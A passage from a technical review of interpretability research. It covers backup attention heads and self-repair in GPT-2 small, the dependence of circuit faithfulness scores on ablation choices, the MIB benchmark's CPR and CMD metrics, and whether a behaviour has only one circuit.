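Gong and colleagues tested whether CoAx would rank the eight known backups above the other 133 candidate heads in GPT-2 small. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. CoAx scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score based on the intact model and 0.603 for plain single-head ablation. Measuring effects in the damaged model without subtracting those in the intact one gave 0.758. Because so few of the candidates are backups, a method can have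 a high AUC and still rank false positives near the top. On average precision, which penalises those more, CoAx scored 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the best intact-model score.

This result is less independent than it looks, because the labels came from a procedure that shares CoAx's main step. Wang and colleagues found the eight backups by removing the same three heads. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by a measure close to Wang's, the AUC was 0.971.

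They also tested whether the top eight heads make the circuit more complete. They removed the Name Movers from both the circuit and the model and compared the resulting drops in the logit difference:

| Circuit | Gap between the two drops |
|---|---|
| Primary circuit, without backups | 0.47 |
| Plus eight random heads | 0.50 |
| With the published backups | 0.30 |
| Plus CoAx's top eight | 0.24 |
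| Plus the eight heads with the largest effects in the damaged model | 0.18 |

CoAx cuts the gap from 0.47 to 0.24, slightly more than the published backups do. The simpler selection in the last row reduces it further, but many of its heads seem to be important for everything. Ablating them along with the Name Movers changed the model's predictions on unrelated text more than three times as much as ablating CoAx's selection did.

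This test covers only one knockout, so CoAx's score does not apply to the mixed sets of heads that produced the largest gaps in Wang and colleagues' own completeness test.

The evidence from other tasks and models is positive but weaker. CoAx's ranking correlated positively with an independent measure of repair in 11 of 12 held-out comparisons across four kinds of head, but the average correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also used CoAx to add heads to induction circuits in eight other models. Its choices beat random heads in all eight, but beat the model's next strongest induction heads in only five.

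CoAx also depends on having the right primary set. In a preprint, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios of heads for 16 that did about as much damage as the Name Movers. Removing these trios gave an average AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. CoAx therefore doesn't just respond to damage in general, but a researcher who starts with the wrong heads will get a ranking that looks just as precise and is useless for finding the backups.

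### Holding later components fixed

In *Slaying the Hydra*, also a preprint, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prevent the backups from responding to reveal the primaries' own importance.

The method comes from the philosophy of the broken bottle. To see that Suzy's rock broke it, hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never touched the bottle. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle now survives. In a model, the researcher patches a set of components *M* and pins some later components *W*, the witnesses, to the values they have on the original prompt. With *a* for the clean prompt and *a′* for the corrupted one, the noising effect becomes

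*Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*), *W*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a′*), *W*(*a*)).

Researchers seldom know in advance which components to pin, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many random choices of pinned components, or witnesses. They also patch components in sets, which reveals the joint effect of a primary component and its backup when both happen to fall in the same set. They call the result a witness-integrated effect.

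In GPT-2 small, ordinary noising ranks the backup components above the primary ones, with effects of 0.74 and 0.14. Witness integration reverses the order, with effects of 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the primaries. This is the order expected from what is already known about the circuit, so the result is a good sanity check, but it isn't evidence that the method would find an unknown backup.

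Testing many random sets is too slow for a large model, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues train a search algorithm, JuntaLearner, to find the sets worth testing. It works as follows:

1. Give every head the same chance of selection.
2. Draw several sets of heads, patch each set, and measure how far the logit difference falls. Pin witnesses if the chosen settings include them.
3. Adjust the chances so that heads from the more damaging sets come up more often.
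4. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets.
5. Rank the heads by the adjustments they received during training.

Unlike CoAx, JuntaLearner doesn't need a primary set. It starts with large sets of heads, so it can detect heads that matter only in combination. Training this way worked better than training on single heads in all three models tested (GPT-2 small, Qwen 3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B).

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared it with ordinary noising of one head at a time on five tasks in each model. They scored faithfulness, kill (the damage from ablating the circuit), and net (kill minus the average damage to the other tasks). The scores weight small circuits more heavily.

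| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| JuntaLearner, best setting for each task and score | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

With one setting per model, the two methods roughly tie. The last row is more favourable to JuntaLearner, but each score is the best of many runs, which will raise the averages even if the settings differ only by chance. JuntaLearner has a clearer advantage in speed on large models. On the slowest task with Llama, it took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact noising. It was slower than exact noising on the two smaller models.

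Pinning the witnesses, the step the method is named after, didn't reliably help. Pinning all eligible components lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen, it raised the net score but lowered the faithfulness and kill scores. Most of the benefit for circuit discovery therefore seems to come from patching components in sets.

### Whether ablation switches anything on

Gong and colleagues describe a backup that stays dormant until the primary components are lost. In the preprint *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead that the later component pushes against the primary component's signal all along, and that an ablation only weakens the signal it responds to.

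An ordinary ablation can't distinguish these accounts, because it compares only two states, with the primary present and with it gone. A switch and a steady slope can produce the same two measurements. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the primary's signal by degrees. They used pairs of prompts with opposite answers, and set the activation of the primary (the "core") on a scale they call the dose. At +1 it keeps its natural value, at −1 it takes its value from the other prompt, and at 0 it sits halfway. They then measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer at each dose, and found that between −1 and +1 the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

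contribution = own + γ × dose.

Here "own" is what the component contributes at dose 0, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens. If γ is positive, it is a relay that passes the signal on.

The main experiments used four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B has an own value of −0.33 on true statements and a γ of −0.73. Its contribution is its own value plus γ times the dose. In the intact model, where the dose is 1, it contributes −1.06, which pushes against the correct verdict. It contributes −0.33 at dose 0 and +0.40 at dose −1. Ablating the core to its halfway value (dose 0) therefore raises the neuron's contribution by 0.73. A researcher might call this self-repair, though the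 same formula applies at every dose.

Of the 81 later components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. That ratio may not hold in general, because Ahmad and colleagues picked components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The lines fitted at doses +1, 0 and −1 also explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the contributions at +½ and −½. Rescaling by layer normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the changes Ahmad and colleagues checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's upper figure of 30%, though the tasks and interventions differ.

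The straight line is an approximation. Ahmad and colleagues report that a curve through the same three points predicts the in-between doses about six times better, measured by squared error. Their results support a smooth response, but they say the test doesn't show that the response is linear. The measurements are also averages over hundreds of prompts. The average could look smooth even if a component switched on at a different dose on each prompt, so the data don't fully rule out switching.

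Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, with Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. They tested ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the line, and all seven were counterweights, including four of Wang and colleagues' eight backups, the remaining Name Mover (10.0) and the negative head 10.7, which has by far the steepest slope. Two others had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The last, negative head 11.10, had a curved response that became linear when they also controlled 10.7, so 11.10 seems to receive the core's signal largely through 10.7.

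These slopes agree well with Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements of the same heads. The table lists γ next to the change in each head's noising effect after the three Name Movers are removed.

| Head | Wang and colleagues' label | Change in noising effect | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.25 to +0.27 | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.36 to +0.24 | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup | +0.05 to +0.31 | −0.084 |
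| 11.9 | Backup | up by 0.07 | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup | within 0.02 of no change | −0.018 |
| 10.6 | Backup | up by 0.10 | −0.012 (not reliable) |
| 10.1 | Backup | within 0.02 of no change | −0.004 (not reliable) |

The two groups used different prompts and removed different sets of heads, but the same three heads responded most, in the same order. The dispute is more about how to interpret the response than about which heads respond.

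Neither account fits every head. Heads 10.7 and 11.2 hurt the model while the Name Movers are present and help it once they are removed, as the dose account describes. Head 10.2 does almost nothing before the removal and helps after it, which looks more like a dormant backup, although a head whose own value and slope nearly cancel at dose +1 would look the same. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 have about the same effect with or without the Name Movers, as does 9.0, which the dose experiment couldn't reach. All three have larger denoising effects than noising effects, so something in the intact model other than the Name Movers is masking them.

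A different model also shows a mixture. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), a preprint on model compression, removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one at a time from Pythia 410M. As more were removed, the backup heads responded more strongly, and the heads that had been suppressing the copied answer almost completely stopped doing so. Blocking only the direct signal from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not produce the same backup response. That response therefore seems to depend at least partly on something later in the computation, which would not be expected from a simple switch or a direct counterweight.

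### Whether a backup belongs in the circuit

If a dormant head becomes active only when the primary heads are disabled, it contributes nothing on ordinary prompts, so a circuit that describes only the intact model can correctly omit it. To also predict what happens after damage, a circuit must include the head and specify when it acts. Wang and colleagues' completeness test requires this.

On the dose account, head 11.2 belongs in the circuit even when nothing is ablated, because it lowers the logit difference on ordinary prompts and a circuit without it misdescribes the intact model. If the circuit includes it as a head that counteracts the Name Movers, its extra contribution after an ablation needs no separate mechanism, and "backup" would be a misleading name for it.

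The choice also affects which heads a search should look for. CoAx ranks heads higher when their effect grows in size, in either direction. By Vaidyanathan and colleagues' figures, head 10.7's effect on the logit difference goes from −1.25 to +0.27 when the Name Movers are removed. Because the effect shrinks in size, a ranking by growth would probably place the head near the bottom, yet this increase of 1.52 helps the model more than any other change in the table. Researchers who use CoAx to explain self-repair therefore need to check separately for heads that stop lowering the logit difference.

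## What a faithfulness score measures

Adding a missing backup head brings a circuit closer to what the model does, but it may not raise the circuit's faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues' naive IOI circuit had no backup heads and half as many heads overall as their full circuit, yet it scored better. The score also depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model, sometimes so much that a circuit that gives worse answers scores higher.

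### Six choices behind one number

Miller and colleagues list six choices that a researcher makes before a faithfulness test gives a number:

1. How finely to divide the model, for example into heads and MLP layers or into single neurons.
2. Whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths.
3. What to put in the activation's place: zeros, a mean, a value from another prompt, or noise.
4. Whether to treat a component separately at each token position.
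5. Whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one.
6. Whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

Seven well-known studies made these choices in seven different ways:

| Study | Parts | Intervention | Token positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads and neurons, as nodes | Clean values into the circuit | All |
| Factual recall | Layers, as nodes | Clean values into the circuit | Specific |
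| IOI | Heads, as nodes | Mean values outside the circuit | Specific |
| ACDC | Heads and MLP layers, by edge | Corrupted values outside the circuit | All |
| Docstring | Heads, as nodes | Clean values into the circuit | All |
| Greater-Than | Heads and MLP layers, by path | Corrupted values outside the circuit | All |
| Athletes' sports | Heads and MLP layers, by path | Corrupted values outside the circuit | Specific |

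Wang and colleagues' score of 87% therefore belongs to one row of this table. Miller and colleagues scored the same circuit again with other settings:

- Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores.
- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was clear for nodes (*p* = 0.00001) but not statistically significant for edges.
- Ablating at every token position, not just those the circuit specifies, lowered the score.
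- Averaging over more of the three-name sentences raised it.
- Sentences that mention the repeated name first scored higher than those that mention it second.

When the circuit was tested as a set of edges at specific token positions, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model does. This is awkward because Wang and colleagues described their circuit this way but tested it only as a set of heads. Miller and colleagues think that Wang and colleagues would have trusted the circuit much less if they had seen a score above 100% or below 0%, and might have included different edges.

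The score even depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. This second calculation also gives substantially higher scores on the real data.

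The percentages for single prompts vary widely. The middle half spans up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reach tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the model itself scores the two names almost equally on those prompts and the formula divides by a number close to 0. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but differ from it on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend checking the worst case as well as the average.

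They found similar problems with two other circuits. On the Docstring task, the circuit did much better under mean ablation of edges than under resampling of edges. Another circuit, in the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, helps to name which of three sports an athlete plays. With mean ablation of the whole model, the answer was right about a third of the time, as one would expect from guessing. With resampling it was never right, because the inserted values came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, and the circuit also scored 0%. (The researchers who published this circuit only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the 0% doesn't refute them.)

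### Which ablation is right

Miller and colleagues tested whether one ablation is the correct one on the Tracr model that computes the proportion of "x" tokens, because its program is known. One of its edges runs from the token vectors to an attention head and carries only the tokens' positions. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling this edge changes nothing and the circuit can leave it out, but zeroing the edge removes the position information, so the circuit has to include it. The program therefore has two correct circuits, one for each ablation.

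The choice of ablation explains a poor result for ACDC. Conmy and colleagues searched using resampling ablation but compared the results with the circuit required under zero ablation. Neither ACDC nor the two older methods they tried recovered that circuit fully. Miller and colleagues adapted the two older methods to work on edges and compared all three methods with the circuit required under resampling ablation, which all three recovered perfectly. A circuit can therefore have low overlap with a reference circuit just because the two were found with different ablations.

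Some of the six choices have a right answer. If the claim is about edges, the test should ablate edges, and if the claim specifies token positions, the test should too. The right replacement value depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the researcher wants the circuit to include whatever determines that a name should come next, and mean ablation if the researcher takes that as given.

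Much of the score's sensitivity is therefore not a fault, since different ablations define different tasks for the circuit. But this doesn't justify its sensitivity to the number of sentences in the mean or to when the percentage is calculated, because nobody makes those choices to define a task.

### Conditions the circuit never meets in normal use

A faithfulness test replaces nearly all of the model's components, so the few that remain run on altered inputs. Patching a single component, by contrast, leaves the rest of the model running almost normally.

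Head 9.9, a Name Mover, reads the outputs of all 108 heads in the nine layers before it. Only 13 of those heads belong to the IOI circuit, so the test replaces the outputs of the other 95 with averages, or with values from a sentence about Gary, Nora and Naomi. The 13 circuit heads still carry information about Mary and John, the names in the original sentence. Each value may be normal by itself, but no sentence would produce this mixture. Layer normalisation then rescales the mixture, so the replacement values also affect how strongly head 9.9 responds to the outputs of the 13 circuit heads.

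Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this context distortion. They wanted to know whether it can make the worse of two circuits score higher. They compared circuits of equal size, so that neither could gain from having more parts, and took two measurements of each:

- **Faithfulness.** On 100 prompts, they ablated everything outside the circuit and measured how close its output probabilities came to the intact model's, using KL divergence.
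- **Agreement.** On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, mistakes included. For this they always resampled the rest of the model, with values from three other prompts in turn. (On the Greater-Than task, they counted valid year endings instead.)

They call a pair misranked if the circuit with lower agreement has the higher faithfulness.

Their circuits came from four published analyses (IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring, and a circuit for predicting the letters of an acronym) and from ten small InterpBench models, whose circuits are known. They first made new circuits by editing these, swapping anything from one component to 75% of them for components from outside. This involves no discovery algorithm, so any misranking comes from the evaluation. The table gives the share of misranked pairs among the edited circuits for the four published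 analyses:

| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than, using faithfulness under zero ablation to choose within a pair was slightly less accurate than choosing at random. On IOI, though, mean ablation misranked more pairs than zero ablation did.

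Geng and colleagues then compared circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. They ran each discovery method 30 times on every task. On the four published tasks under resampling, the worse circuit of a pair scored higher in 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. Over all four methods, the rate was 18.0% under resampling, 27.6% under mean ablation and 41.2% under zero ablation. The rate under resampling was similar when they replaced KL divergence with the logit difference (16.4%) or a difference in probabilities (17.6%).

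To test whether the abnormal conditions cause this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals. For each restoration, they chose between 5% and 80% of the components receiving ablated values and supplied the intact model's value for every edge into those components that a circuit left out. They tried up to 50 restorations on each pair, then checked the successful ones on the held-out prompts. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one restoration put the better circuit ahead on both sets of prompts. Restoring 80% of the receiving components was enough in 92 pairs, and restoring about 5%, typically a single component with 17 edges, was enough in 60.

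### How far the misrankings count against the score

A weakness of the agreement measure is that it also depends on an ablation. Geng and colleagues measured agreement under resampling throughout, so a misranking under zero ablation shows that zero ablation and resampling disagree. The two can disagree without either being wrong. For example, in the program with the position edge, a circuit that lacks the edge gives perfect answers under resampling and fails under zeroing. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore doesn't establish which ablation is wrong.

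The InterpBench models offer a better check because their circuits are known. In one of them, zero ablation misranked 129 of 180 comparisons between the known circuit and an edited copy, with a mean gap in agreement of 61 percentage points. The known circuit gives the model's answer 99.9% of the time, so gaps that large must come from badly damaged copies that outscored it. Anyone using zero ablation to identify that mechanism would usually have rejected the right circuit. Resampling misranked only 50 of 1,769 comparisons with the known circuits across all ten models, and none of those 50 had a gap of 5 points or more. This result is less reassuring because the score and the agreement measure used the same ablation.

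The results for discovered circuits under resampling have a different problem because most of the gaps are tiny. Among the 959 misranked pairs on the four published tasks, the median gap in agreement was 0.67 points, and only 36 pairs had a gap of at least 5. With 100 prompts and three resampled runs of each, 0.67 points usually amounts to 2 answers out of 300. Another 100 prompts could easily reverse a gap that small, so part of the 13% to 24% is probably chance. Gaps of at least 5 points were more common among the edited circuits (333 of 2,879 misranked pairs), but those included circuits that the researchers had deliberately damaged.

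KL divergence and agreement also measure different things. A small change in the probabilities can change the answer when the top two are nearly tied, while a much larger change may not. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that a circuit can reproduce the model's answers without containing the model's mechanism.

The 96 reversals out of 100 pairs in the restoration experiment are weaker evidence than they seem, because each pair had up to 50 chances to reverse. If each attempt had a 10% chance of reversing a pair by luck, 50 independent attempts would reverse more than 99% of pairs at least once. The actual attempts weren't independent, and most of the reversals held up on held-out prompts, but this shows only that a given restoration has a consistent effect on a given pair. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. It would help to know how often the same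 procedure turns a correctly ranked pair into a misranked one. As they point out, restored signals can also supply information that the circuit would not compute itself.

The experiment shows that changing the inputs to a single component can change which of two circuits scores higher. Two circuits with close scores under one ablation should therefore count as tied, unless other tests distinguish them.

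An older dispute concerns a similar problem inside a single activation. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described an "interpretability illusion" in which patching part of an activation changes the output through what Geng and colleagues call a dormant pathway. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for Rome and −1 for Paris, but no later component reads it. Later components do read the second number, but it is always 0. If a researcher patches only the diagonal direction (1, 1), using the value from the Rome prompt, the Paris activation changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second number now has a value it never takes in normal use, and the output changes, so the diagonal appears to be where the model stores the city. Wu, Geiger and others replied in 2024 that even explanations everyone would accept can count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases reported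 in real models came from how Makelov and his co-authors had trained and evaluated their directions. The reply leaves the arithmetic standing, so the disagreement is mainly about how often such cases occur and whether they make an explanation wrong. (Geiger is also a co-author of the version of the original paper published in 2024.)

### Summarising faithfulness over circuit sizes

Faithfulness usually changes with the size of the circuit, so a fair comparison of discovery methods has to cover many sizes. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller and others, 2025) compares methods across circuit sizes on four models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes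 a competition that used the benchmark.

Each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. MIB measures the faithfulness of each on a scale where 1 is the intact model, plots faithfulness against size, and summarises the curve in two ways:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. The best score is 0.

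The two can disagree when a circuit overshoots, which means that it favours the right answer more strongly than the model does. Here are two invented methods, with three equally weighted ranges of sizes:

| Method | Small | Medium | Large | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.30 | 0.57 |

Method B scores better on CPR and worse on CMD because it overshoots. Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR to find circuits that do the task well and CMD to explain what the model does, including when it does something undesirable. CMD is therefore the right metric for testing whether a circuit is the mechanism.

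Overshoot is large in practice. On the IOI task in Gemma 2, a version of EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. The CPR means that its circuits favoured the right name about three times as strongly as the model did, on average. The same circuits cannot have produced both scores, because a curve that averages 3.20 must lie at least 2.20 from 1 on average. The method must have used different circuits for each measure, presumably by keeping only helpful edges for CPR and both helpful and harmful edges for CMD.

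EAP-IG was the strongest of MIB's baselines on most tasks, with a CMD usually below 0.15, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. The replacement value also affected CMD. On IOI in GPT-2 small, plain EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it estimated the effect of inserting values from another prompt, and 0.29 when it estimated the effect of mean ablation. MIB tests all circuits with values from another prompt, so part of this difference may be because the first search used the same kind of replacement as the test.

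The order changes on InterpBench, where the methods try to recover a known circuit. EAP with mean values scored 0.78 (higher is better), EAP with values from another prompt scored 0.73, and the version of EAP-IG with the high CPR scored 0.71. Another version of EAP-IG scored 0.81, and random circuits scored 0.44. The models are different, so this isn't a direct contradiction, but it gives little support to the idea that the method with the best CMD is also the best at finding mechanisms.

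Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit part of the competition:

- One team combined the edge scores of several existing methods. Averaging four of them gave a CPR of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. This counts as an improvement on CPR, although it means even more overshoot.
- Another team re-estimated each edge's effect on many resamples of the data and dropped edges whose effect kept changing sign. It also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for helpful edges. Its CMD scores were among the best, at 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama its CMD was 0.45, well behind EAP-IG's 0.14.
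- The last team scored whole paths from input to output. Its CMD on IOI was 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.57 in Qwen 2.5.

Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is a clear winner and that the best one seems to depend on the measure. Many combinations of model and task have no entry from the teams, and the competition didn't compare running times.

A further problem, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out, is that CPR and CMD both give equal weight to equal differences in circuit size. On MIB's scale, the range from 20% to 50% of the model counts about three times as much as everything up to 10%, even though nearly every method does well with half the model and only small circuits are easy to explain. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show two curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen 3. In the first, a small circuit recovers the behaviour, while the second needs a larger circuit and then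 overshoots. The second curve scores better on both CPR and CMD. Their own summary measure uses a logarithmic scale of sizes, which gives small circuits more weight and reverses the order.

### Reporting more than one number

The simplest remedy is to score a circuit under several ablations and report all the results. The CircuitKIT toolkit, from the company Lexsi Labs, does this as part of a wider set of checks. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe six:

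1. Faithfulness when corrupted values replace everything outside the circuit.
2. Faithfulness under zero ablation and two kinds of mean ablation.
3. How much the circuit changes when the search uses a different sample of data.
4. Whether the score survives paraphrased prompts, irrelevant extra sentences and other kinds of corrupted prompt.
5. Whether the circuit beats random circuits of equal size, and circuits chosen for their large weights.
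6. Whether the circuit works on a related task, such as IOI with two sentences of context.

The toolkit also keeps scores below 0, which some software would cut off, and marks a score as invalid when the clean and corrupted baselines are too close together to divide by their difference. Seth and colleagues justify the range of checks by saying that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, a finding they credit to Miller and colleagues. But Miller and colleagues reported large changes in the scores of individual circuits, and Geng and colleagues' pairs are more direct evidence of reversals.

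Additional metrics help only if one can be wrong when the others are right. Geng and colleagues found that in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons of discovered circuits, the circuit with lower agreement scored better on all three of KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference. All three metrics came from the same ablated run, so any distortion in that run affected all three. A second ablation is therefore a better check than a second metric computed from the same run.

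Faithfulness also needs to be paired with a test of necessity, such as the kill score, which measures the damage from patching out the circuit. This test disturbs the model less, because the circuit is small and everything else keeps running. But the rest of the model can compensate, as GPT-2 small does when it loses the Name Movers, so a low kill score can mean either that the circuit hardly matters or that the model has backups. In a faithfulness test, backups outside the circuit are less able to compensate, but the circuit runs under more unusual conditions. The two tests therefore tend to go wrong for different reasons, and a circuit that does well on both is more credible than one that scores very high on only one.

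Even then, the circuit may consist of parts that the model needs for almost everything. Vaidyanathan and colleagues check for this with their net score, which subtracts the average damage to other tasks from the kill score on the main task. Suppose a circuit's kill score is 0.8 on IOI and 0.1, 0.3, 0 and −0.2 on four other tasks. They count the −0.2 as 0, so that an improvement on one task can't offset damage to another. The average damage is then 0.1 and the net score is 0.7. They also cap the score on the main task at 1, so that damage beyond what patching all the components causes doesn't raise the net score. A set of heads that tracks word order might have a kill score of 0.8 on all five tasks, which would give it a net score of 0.

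## Whether a behaviour has only one circuit

Even if a circuit scores high on faithfulness, kill and net, another circuit for the same behaviour may score just as high. Statisticians call a model identifiable if only one setting of its parameters fits the data. For example, someone who can observe only that two numbers add up to 10 can't tell whether they are 3 and 7 or 4 and 6, however often they check the sum. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to explanations of neural networks and ask whether only one explanation passes the field's usual tests.

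### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logic gates so that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

An invented network shows how XOR can have several circuits. Three neurons, *p*, *q* and *r*, feed the output, and the network answers 1 if *p* + *r* − 3*q* is above 0.5:

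| Inputs | *p* | *q* | *r* | All three: *p* + *r* − 3*q* | Without *r*: *p* − 3*q* | Without *p*: *r* − 3*q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Each of the last three columns gives the right answer for every input, so there are three circuits with no errors. In the three-neuron circuit, *q* acts as an AND gate and *r* as an OR gate, but *p* takes three values and can be interpreted in two ways. It is a second OR gate if only 0 counts as "off", and a second AND gate if both 0 and 1 do. Under either reading, the states of the three gates determine the right output for every input.

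Méloux and colleagues tested an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits in it that made no errors, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that carry out each algorithm's steps. They tested each placement of an algorithm in the network by copying a neuron's value from another input, making the matching change in the algorithm, and checking that the two outputs still agreed. They found 159 placements that passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

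As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. These are undercounts, because Méloux and colleagues searched only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation, and preferring the simplest didn't narrow the explanations to one either.

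The totals overstate the problem, since two circuits count as rivals even if they differ by one edge and carry out the same algorithm. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so circuits can pass the test easily. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, but adding more gates didn't reduce it further. Rival circuits also appeared in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

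### An argument that large models must have many circuits

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that language models must have several circuits for the same task that share few edges. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who sorted edges into AND and OR gates.) Their argument has three steps:

1. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to each logit on each prompt. A circuit's effect is then the sum of its edges' amounts.
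2. Round these sums to a grid. If there are more circuits of a given size than cells in the grid, at least two circuits must fall in the same cell and produce nearly the same logits. If there are enough circuits per cell, some pair in the same cell must also share few edges.
3. The model prefers its answer by some margin. If its logits are 10 for "Mary" and 6 for "John", and a circuit changes each by less than 2, the answer is still "Mary".

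Suppose there are 100 edges and each circuit contains 10 of them, so there are about 17 trillion possible circuits. If each edge adds between −1 and 1 to a single logit difference, each circuit's total effect lies between −10 and 10. Rounding these totals to the nearest 0.01 leaves 2,001 possible values, so on average more than eight billion circuits share each value.

However, each additional prompt or logit adds a dimension to the grid. With five measurements there are about 3 × 10¹⁶ cells, nearly 2,000 times the number of circuits, so the counting argument no longer guarantees anything. Chen and colleagues describe this growth as polynomial, but by their own formula it is exponential in the number of measurements. Real models have far more edges than this example, but real tests also use hundreds of prompts. The paper gives no figures showing that the condition holds for a real model.

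The second step has a bigger gap. Two circuits in the same cell match each other but may not match the model. Most small sets of edges probably can't do the task at all, and two useless circuits can agree perfectly. Chen and colleagues close the gap by assuming that the circuits' logits stay close to the model's. They also assume that effects add up linearly, which is doubtful when a circuit omits 97% of the edges. The argument makes rival circuits plausible, but it doesn't prove that any particular model has them.

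### Two IOI circuits with few edges in common

Chen and colleagues also searched directly for other circuits behind the same behaviour. Their algorithm learns which edges to keep, and they added a penalty for reusing edges from circuits it had already found. They tested each circuit by setting everything outside it to zero and measuring how often the circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated name.

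In GPT-2 small, the search found two IOI circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both were right every time. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges. On eight other benchmarks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11% and were right at least 91% of the time. Without the penalty, two runs overlapped by 19% to 26%.

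These two circuits don't seem to produce the answer independently. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. Either the few edges the circuits share are essential, or the remaining edges outside the second circuit interfere with it.

The circuits found in 20 runs of the search on the IOI task also shared a small core of 11 edges, out of 7,382 different edges used across all the runs. Chen and colleagues take this small overlap as evidence against a common core, but 20 unrelated circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them. The 11 edges alone also give the right answer more than 90% of the time.

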